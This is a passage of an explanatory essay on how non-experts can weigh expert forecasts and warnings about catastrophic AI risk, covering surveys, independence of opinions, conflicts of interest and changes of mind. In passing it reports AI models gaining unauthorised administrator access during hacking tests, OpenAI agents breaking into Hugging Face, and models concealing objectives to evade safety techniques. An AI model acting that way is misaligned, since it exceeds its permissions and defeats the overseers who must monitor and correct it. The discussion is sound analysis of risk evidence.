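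That number makes the problem look worse than it is. If both forecasters answered the same questions, tens of thousands would be enough, though this is still more than anyone will ever answer. More importantly, the dispute over AI is often about much larger probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of thirty unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If her figures had been right, the probability of that would have been only

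0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.001

so thirty forecasts would be enough to expose her. The real difficulty is to find thirty disasters that resemble an AI takeover, and here Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is very strong.

They conclude that governments should not base burdensome policies on these numbers. A democratic state owes an explanation to the people it burdens, such as companies that it forbids to release their models openly, and a forecaster's guess of 10% is a poor explanation. They also suspect that the guesses are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting.

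In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that probabilities can still be useful for policy, even for rare or unique events. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she had a stake in the question. One of her reasons is accountability, since others can track who predicts AI progress well when people state probabilities. That answers the complaint about vague warnings better than the complaint about extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

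Officials who refuse to estimate the risk still have to choose whether to act on it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if the danger is real. It is worth the money if the chance of that loss is above one in a thousand. Officials who say nobody knows the probability still act as though it were higher than that if they adopt the precaution and lower if they reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. This avoids relying on any one forecaster's number, but somebody still has to decide how wide the range should be.

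## How much should agreement among experts count?

Officials could set that range by asking many experts instead of relying on one. But agreement among them is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Officials need to know who answered, who did not, and how many were repeating what they had heard from one another.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

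The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Each person saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| What the question named as the cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
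| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 52%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16%, close to the real result for the first version. "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" is therefore true of the researcher in the middle but leaves out how much the others differed. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

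The third version should have produced the lowest figures, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Yet both the median and the mean were higher, and AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. Naming a specific mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Grace and her co-authors also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but it would still be unwise to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

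### The people who did not answer

Grace (2024) posted a summary of the survey results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and one reader objected that many AI researchers are not worried about AI and may never have opened the survey. If so, respondents would be more alarmed than the profession as a whole.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several replies to the concern that people worried about AI risk were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The best reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, by their own account. These respondents had no obvious reason to seek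 out a survey on AI risk.

This makes a large bias unlikely, though nobody knows what the other 85% would have said. Some groups were underrepresented. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so the survey is a better guide to the views of working researchers than to those of the most eminent. Women were about 66% as likely to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely, and they gave higher estimates of the risk. Correcting for these gaps would move the result in different directions.

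Choosing a different group to ask can matter far more. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience almost the same question before their talk, and the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. They had asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may explain part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to self-selection, since people already worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

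The 2023 answers are also old. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the gap between their results may not reflect a large shift in opinion. Researchers can also want to slow down because of jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting anyone to lose control of AI.

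### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The experts take some care over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). That is still far less than the 80 hours the median sceptic spent on the institute's 2023 debate.

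The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

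The next round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, turned to catastrophe. The institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and it asked about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for the experts:

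| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So two experts can agree about how dangerous each future would be and still give very different risk estimates, because they disagree about which future is coming. The right-hand column is more relevant to anyone who accepts the much shorter timelines that the AI Futures Project published in November.

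These figures aren't directly comparable with those of AI Impacts because they measure different things. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, and people could lose power permanently without mass deaths.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about extinction in the institute's earlier work, but they are much closer on this kind of accident, which resembles past events.

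### When another opinion adds evidence

Suppose five respected scientists warn that AI will cause a catastrophe. Goldman uses probability theory to show that their five warnings may be no stronger evidence than one.

His argument depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Imagine a scientist who would issue a warning with probability 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. A novice who starts out thinking the danger 5% likely has odds of 1 to 19, and hearing her warning multiplies those odds by 3:

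1/19 × 3 = 3/19, and 3 ÷ (3 + 19) ≈ 14%

Now a second scientist agrees with her. The novice should multiply the odds again, by this ratio:

P(second agrees | first warns, danger real) ÷ P(second agrees | first warns, danger not real)

If the second scientist formed his opinion separately and is just as reliable, the ratio is 3 again. If he believes whatever she believes, he is certain to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and his agreement changes nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers who copy the guru's beliefs.

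The ratio is still 1 even if the follower agrees with her only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as he is equally likely to agree whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

| Who warns | Combined likelihood ratio | Novice's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist | 3 | 14% |
| One scientist and any number of pure followers | 3 | 14% |
| Two independent scientists | 3² = 9 | 32% |
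| Five scientists who partly rely on one another (3 for the first, 1.5 for each of the rest) | 3 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 15 | 44% |
| Five independent scientists | 3⁵ = 243 | 93% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of a warning about AI, and the 5% is only a starting point. A novice who took that starting point from the AI Impacts median and then added the warnings of researchers whose opinions were already included in it would count those opinions twice. In the table, five warnings can raise a novice's estimate from 5% to 14% or to 93%, depending on the experts' *independence*, the degree to which each formed an opinion without relying on the others.

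Experts can talk to each other and still be independent. In the case of the cracked bridge, another engineer could inspect the girder herself. Or she could listen to the first engineer's reasons, look for objections he had missed, and agree only after finding that those objections failed. Goldman accepts both as independent because either way she had a chance to notice if the first engineer was wrong.

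A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose three independent scientists warn of a danger, while one equally reliable scientist and ten followers deny it. The three are outnumbered eleven to three, but the combined likelihood ratio is 27 × 1/3 = 9, which raises the novice's estimate from 5% to 32%. Similarly, Goldman would not expect a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

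### Are followers really worthless?

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) argues that a dependent opinion can add something, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. He agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but gives a qualified defence of it.

One case that supports him is an engineer who knows the work of twenty colleagues, decides to trust one of them completely, and from then on repeats whatever that colleague says about bridges. Her opinion of the crack is a copy, but her choice of whom to copy is evidence for the council, because she was better placed than the councillors to see who was reliable. Goldman could reply that the council should count this evidence once, when deciding how far to trust the colleague, and not again for each bridge. That seems right, but the council would still have learned something from a follower. How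 much it learned depends on how she chose. A novice learns nothing from someone who just follows the most famous scientist in the field, because the newspapers already report who that is.

Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and he explains it with what economists call *information cascades*. These can arise when sensible people speak in turn. Suppose each expert has one private clue, which points towards danger or towards safety with a likelihood ratio of 3, and everyone starts with even odds. An expert whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own clue. If the first two both warn of danger, the odds are 9 to 1. A third expert whose own clue points to safety will work out

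9 × 1/3 = 3

and, with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of danger, will sensibly join the warning. So will everyone after her. A thousand warnings would then contain the evidence of two people, and any number of clues pointing to safety would stay private. A run of reassurances could start in the same way.

Warnings about AI often come in quick succession. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that prominent figures had backed one researcher's warning, with Christiano speaking of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano was not necessarily following the first researcher, since he had worked on AI safety for years and had plenty of evidence of his own. But to judge how much his support adds, a listener should check what he was saying before the other warning appeared.

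The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may presume experts to be independent unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often get their ideas from the same third party, even when they have never influenced each other. Goldman's presumption is safer for AI risk, because many of the people who warn about it have read the same few books and papers, and many sceptics trained in the same laboratories and judge AI by the same products.

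Agreement among language models is an extreme case. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Asking them to reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Companies train such models on overlapping collections of text, which presumably include articles about what researchers think of the risk. The models' answers therefore shouldn't count as 241 separate opinions, and they may add little to the surveys.

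### What a list of signatures shows

An open letter is a poor way to collect independent opinions. Survey respondents answer separately and in private, whereas people asked to sign a letter all see the same text and often the names of earlier signatories. Someone who is unsure may reasonably trust Hinton and Bengio's judgement and sign for that reason. Readers can't tell her signature from that of a colleague who spent a year on the question.

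The organisers also want a text that many people can accept. Because the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90%. Nonexperts can agree with it too. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters endorsed the same sentence, and a survey of Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did. If a scientist would probably sign whether or not she had seen evidence of serious danger, her signature is only weak evidence of that danger.

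Readers of an open letter usually cannot tell how many people were asked to sign it. Three hundred signatures would be impressive if the organisers had asked 400 scientists, but much less so if they had asked 20,000. Nor can readers tell whether those who did not sign disagreed, disliked the wording, had an employer who objected or never opened the email. AI Impacts at least reports that 85% of the people it wrote to did not reply, and it has compared some of them with those who did.

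Two signatures from Turing Award winners are enough to show that some serious scientists worry about extinction, and hundreds more add little evidence for that. A list of names doesn't show whether most scientists are worried or how worried they are. Letters would attract fewer signatures but be more informative if each signer wrote down a probability before seeing anyone else's and added a sentence on what had convinced them.

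### Hinton's two numbers

Expert opinions are also harder to add up when experts adjust them to reflect each other's views. In 2024 Hinton said that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He suggested 10 to 20% as a figure that accounted for the opinions of everybody he knew.

Hinton can honestly give both figures because the higher one is his own reading of the evidence, while the lower one summarizes what a group of people think, himself included. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the higher one when they cite him. It is reasonable for him to moderate his view when well-informed colleagues disagree, but a listener who then combines the moderated figure with those colleagues' opinions counts those opinions twice.

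Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50% and three colleagues each say 5%. Giving all four the same weight produces

(50 + 5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 4 ≈ 16%

and Hinton, having done this sum, says 16% in public. A journalist then asks all four for their estimates and averages the answers:

(16 + 5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 4 ≈ 8%

The risk seems to have halved, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The journalist's average counted the colleagues' opinions twice, once directly and once through Hinton. Hinton's own judgement should have had a quarter of the weight but got a sixteenth. People do not really combine opinions by simple averaging, but any method that used the publicly stated estimates would also double-count the colleagues' opinions.

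A listener can avoid this by using the 50% alongside the colleagues' estimates, or by using the 16% alone. Using the 16% alone means trusting Hinton to have sampled his colleagues fairly, and "everybody I know" is not a random sample. Surveys seldom separate respondents' own readings of the evidence from estimates that already allow for what their colleagues think. AI Impacts asks what probability "you put on" extinction, and some respondents will have given the first kind of answer and others the second. Asking for both would be an easy improvement.

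If all four experts made the same adjustment, each would say 16%, and a newspaper could report that they agreed. Their disagreement would remain, but nobody outside the group could see it.

### What disagreement shows

Field notes that published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from 99% (Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun). This disagreement reassures people who think scientists would agree by now if the danger were real, and frightens people who think they would agree by now if AI were safe.

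Disagreement among experts is little evidence either that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. It would be evidence only if it were more likely in one case than in the other. Experts in a young field, with no past takeovers to study, would probably disagree in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Similarly, a council that hears two engineers contradict each other about a crack in a bridge has learned little about whether the bridge is safe, and has to rely on whatever other evidence it has.

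Disagreement among experts counts against anyone who claims certainty. Grace and colleagues conclude from the spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. A speaker who is sure of the answer should therefore explain what so many informed people have missed. Researchers may also underestimate how divided they are. Only 10% of those AI Impacts asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, though the forecasts were spread across many decades.

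An average can hide this kind of division. If all ten experts on one panel put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, while on another panel five say 0.1% and five say 19.9%, both panels have a mean of 10%. An official who trusted all the experts equally and had to decide today could treat the two panels alike.

She should treat the two panels differently if she has time to learn more. On the divided panel, at least half of the experts are far from the truth, presumably because they disagree about facts or methods. Research that settled that disagreement could move her estimate close to zero or close to 20%, so it may be worth a good deal of money. She should also avoid telling the public that experts think the risk is 10%, since none of them does. She should ask how the members of the other panel came to agree. Their 10% figure is well supported if each of them worked it out separately, but if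 they all took it from the same famous paper, she should count their ten estimates as one.

The researchers who answered in 2023 were much more like the divided panel. On the first version of the extinction question, the middle half of their answers spanned 19 percentage points.

The surveyed researchers agreed more about some of the steps toward the conclusion. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and 82% of those who answered thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. There was no consensus on that trait, which is central to Carlsmith's argument. The researchers' agreement about how AI systems behave, which is their own subject, deserves more weight than any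 average of their guesses about extinction.

Although their estimates of the risk differed widely, 70% of those asked said society should give AI safety research more priority than it did at the time.

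## Do interests and changes of mind make a warning more or less credible?

Respondents to a private survey gain little by giving one figure rather than another, but people who speak about AI in public often have a great deal at stake. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, Huang ran one that sells chips, and Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to promote. Each side accuses the other of talking for money, and often the speakers do stand to gain financially, but a nonexpert still has to work out how much that matters.

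### What an interest does to a warning

An interest lowers the weight of a claim only so far as the speaker would have made the claim anyway, whether or not it was true. Take again the scientist who would issue a warning with probability 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, which gives her warning a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose that her employer profits from alarm, and that with probability b this alone would lead her to warn, whatever her evidence. Otherwise she behaves as before. The ratio becomes

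[b + (1 − b) × 0.6] ÷ [b + (1 − b) × 0.2]

If b is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. If b is 1, she would have warned in any case, so the ratio is 1 and her warning is not evidence. The ratio never drops below 1, so learning that someone profits from a warning can be a reason to disregard the warning, but not to think the danger is smaller than you thought before you heard the warning.

A *statement against interest* is a claim that harms the speaker's own interests if people believe it. American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they admit some statements by absent witnesses that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them.

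Personal sacrifice makes a warning more credible only if the prospect of it deters people with weak evidence more than people with strong evidence. It probably often does, since few people give up a salary over a hunch. But if fear for her job silenced the scientist half the time, whatever she had found, she would warn with probability 30% if the danger were real and 10% if it were not, and the ratio would still be 3.

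| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Novice's probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest either way | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| Has a 50% chance of warning for profit alone | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 7% |
| Would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| Pays a cost that mainly deters the unconvinced | 30% | 3% | 10 | 34% |

The percentages are illustrative. In practice, people argue about which row a speaker belongs in.

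### Are company heads advertising?

Critics suspect that company heads issue warnings either to promote their products or to gain an advantage from regulation. A chief executive who says his product may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling customers that it is powerful. And a company that already spends heavily on safety would benefit from a law that made its rivals do the same.

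Anthropic is these critics' best example. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, as in some ways the company's main selling point. An article in The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because the subject set it apart from its competitors. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) adds that the company opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but endorsed a far weaker one, SB 53. A company that wanted credit for supporting rules without being bound by strict ones would behave like that. But Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047, and after legislators made some of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

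Musk is the best example of the second motive. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That same month he set up xAI, which had no model yet and could have used the pause to catch up.

Warnings also cost companies something, however. They can attract political attacks, regulation and lawsuits, and they might frighten investors.

The political harm from issuing warnings is real but hard to measure. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential political figures. The company listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. But its worst quarrel with the government was over its refusal to allow uses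 of its models such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that, after this refusal, President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the models.

The legal risk became clearer on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law because their AI endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their computers and other property. The nonprofits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

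The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rely heavily on the industry's own words, and say of the companies' warnings that "Defendants are not wrong". They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and what Anthropic had told investors two days earlier about the possible scale of an AI catastrophe.

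The court may reject these allegations. But if the plaintiffs win, the warnings will have helped shut down the work of the people who gave them. That risk now gives any executive who was issuing warnings merely as advertising a good reason to stop.

But the nonprofits also sued Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown. The strongest warning they could quote from him was a mild remark about "many important concerns", including whether humanity would keep control of superintelligence. A company head who says little about extinction may therefore end up in court anyway, so warning about it adds less legal risk than it seems to.

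The oldest quotations in the complaint are hard to explain as advertising. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was not founded until that December, and neither man had an AI model to sell. A desire for sales might help explain why they kept warning about AI, but it cannot explain why they started.

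The fear of losing investors turned out to matter least. Anthropic sold 980 million shares on the stock market in November at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Amodei's warnings clearly did not scare buyers away, though the company might have raised more if he had been more cheerful.

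Nonexperts should therefore discount warnings from the heads of AI companies without dismissing them. They should discount them most when a company head describes how powerful the company's products are or proposes rules that the company already follows. They should discount them much less when a company head admits that the company cannot fully control what it sells, because businesses do not want to buy software that disobeys them.

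### A warning that the law requires

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a document describing the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's.

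Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. This is weak evidence of the danger, because investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, while a company rarely suffers for listing too many. A careful lawyer would probably have included the sentence whether the chance of catastrophe was one in ten or one in a million, especially when the chief executive had already discussed it in public. Regulators don't vouch for the contents either, and the cover carries the usual notice that none has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

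The specific facts deserve more weight. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. The company had little reason to invent something its customers would rather not hear. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That statement serves the company's interests, so outside evaluators should check it.

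Nolan reports another admission against Anthropic's own interests. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". In the same document, the founders tell prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Readers should treat that statement as a sales pitch.

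### The other side's interests

Huang told AI companies to go as fast as they could while his own company was selling them chips. He would probably have said this whether or not a slowdown was needed, so nonexperts learn little from the fact that he said it. Zuckerberg's opposition to an agreement to slow down also deserves less weight, because such an agreement would slow Meta. His plea to companies not to race towards recursive self-improvement deserves more weight, because following it could restrict his own business.

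LeCun also has a stake. He co-founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the new kind of system he thinks AI needs, so he benefits if people believe today's models are a dead end. But he described the limits of language models years before co-founding it, just as Musk and Altman warned about AI before they had AI products to sell.

Conflicting interests can be useful. Huamani quotes Musk's argument that companies should test one another's models because competitors "have an incentive to keep the others honest". A rival's report of a fault would need checking, because the rival would like to find one. If the rival looked hard and found nothing, its verdict would be more credible than the maker's, because it would be speaking against its own interest. This works only if the companies are really rivals. SpaceX competes with Anthropic but, according to Ortutay, is also one of the few customers that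 provide a large part of its revenue.

Campaigners and safety researchers have the opposite interest from Huang's. Donors support the Future of Life Institute because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and a safety researcher who decided that it wasn't would weaken the case for her own grant. Goldman considered this sort of shared bias hard to spot. However, many safety researchers chose the work because they were already worried, and some could earn far more by building AI. Funding therefore doesn't explain well why they first became concerned, but it may make it harder for them to change their minds.

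The nonprofits behind the November lawsuit say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with AI. California allows private plaintiffs to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so they would have needed to claim something like this anyway. A campaigner is much more informative when she reports that a danger has turned out smaller than she expected.

### Silence and the OpenAI dismissals

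Silence is also evidence. The scientist with no interest either way has a 40% chance of staying quiet if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it is not, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and is mildly reassuring. If speaking out would go against her interests, as in the last row of the table, those chances rise to 70% and 97%, and the ratio to 0.72. A novice then learns less from her silence, and would learn nothing from the silence of someone who would never speak out.

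OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team in autumn 2026 shows how employment can have this effect. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent audit. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company insisted the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

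*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes the researchers' very different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had objected to her accessing an executive's email, although it had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

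OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The three say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but plenty of people use them for ordinary privacy. The setting also deletes messages that might have shown whether the researchers leaked anything.

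An outsider cannot tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can break a rule like anyone else. Either way, if other employees believe that speaking to outside evaluators could get them fired, those who are only moderately worried will probably keep quiet. The three wrote that colleagues were already afraid to speak up. They have an interest in saying this, but one would also expect such fear after an abrupt dismissal with no public explanation.

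Employees may also raise concerns only within their company. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

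Some insiders do speak freely. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and kept his job. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the decade at above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano gave his Toronto warning just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If Anthropic's staff can speak this openly, a listener can infer more from their silence than from the silence of people who fear dismissal. But their warnings would then gain less credibility from the risk of speaking out.

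Kokotajlo took a much larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. His choice is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the dangers of AI.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In May 2023 Hinton told The New York Times that he had left Google after about ten years. He had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed that. He said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. He also said the company had acted very responsibly, which makes a grudge an unlikely explanation for his warning.

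Hinton gave up a senior position at a leading AI company. He also lost some peace of mind about his career, and said that part of him regretted his life's work. But he was 75 and had been thinking of retiring, so he probably sacrificed much less by leaving than a 35-year-old researcher would have.

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, when ChatGPT made him reconsider his view that human-level AI was decades away. In March 2023 he signed the same call for a pause as Musk, and he later told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He kept his professorship in Montreal but redirected his research towards safety. He has said that he knew the arguments for years but did not take them seriously enough, partly because it is hard to accept that one's own work might be harmful.

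Yoshua Bengio's interests have shifted since he changed his mind about AI risk in 2023. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop safer AI and whose donors include the Future of Life Institute. Its funding depends partly on people taking the risk seriously, so his later warnings add less evidence. The evidence from his change of mind is no weaker, because in 2023 his reputation gave him reasons not to raise the alarm.

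### When a conversion is evidence

Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's opinion can deserve extra weight because the expert used to hold a different one. The change must seem to come from evidence, and the expert must not seem biased. Bennington thinks a novice should sometimes follow such a convert even against the current consensus.

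One of his examples is the physicist Richard Muller, a former climate sceptic who came to accept that the world is warming and that humans are the main cause. Muller had led a new study of temperature records, partly funded by a foundation linked to the Koch family, who made much of their fortune in oil. He had new information, he could explain what had persuaded him, and his conclusion was unwelcome to people who had shared his doubts.

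Bennington's second example is more ambiguous. Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, claimed that a piece of an alien craft might be orbiting Jupiter, and his colleagues criticised him for it. Someone who accepts damage to his reputation may have very good evidence, or he may value the attention more than the reputation he loses. A novice should therefore consider what a convert gained as well as what he gave up.

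Hinton passes these tests fairly well. He became far more famous after leaving Google, but he was already one of the most respected people in his field. He could also explain why he changed his mind, which was largely that digital systems can pool what they learn better than brains can. That makes his change of mind significant evidence that powerful AI may come sooner, but much weaker evidence that people would lose control of it.

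Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are also less than twice as much evidence as one would be, because the two men are old colleagues who were reacting to the same few systems in the same few months. Anyone who counts their changes of mind should also count the people who saw the same evidence and kept their views. LeCun was one, and the typical researcher did not move much either. The median estimate of extinction risk in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% in both 2022, before ChatGPT, and 2023.

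Some people have instead lowered their estimates of AI risk, including worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate who did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. They had new information and could explain why it changed their estimates.

Altman's changes of mind are harder to interpret. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The reversal suited OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that licensing had become a worse idea. In September 2026 he said he favoured slowing down, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The House Democrats wrote in October that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models. Such a pause is expensive, which makes his latest position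 more credible. But by then he was also under pressure from Congress, and a pause was a good way to relieve it.

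## Do endorsements by celebrities and experts change what the public believes?

Experiments can help show how much weight the public gives a famous person's warning. This is a separate question from how much weight the warning deserves, which a novice can try to work out.

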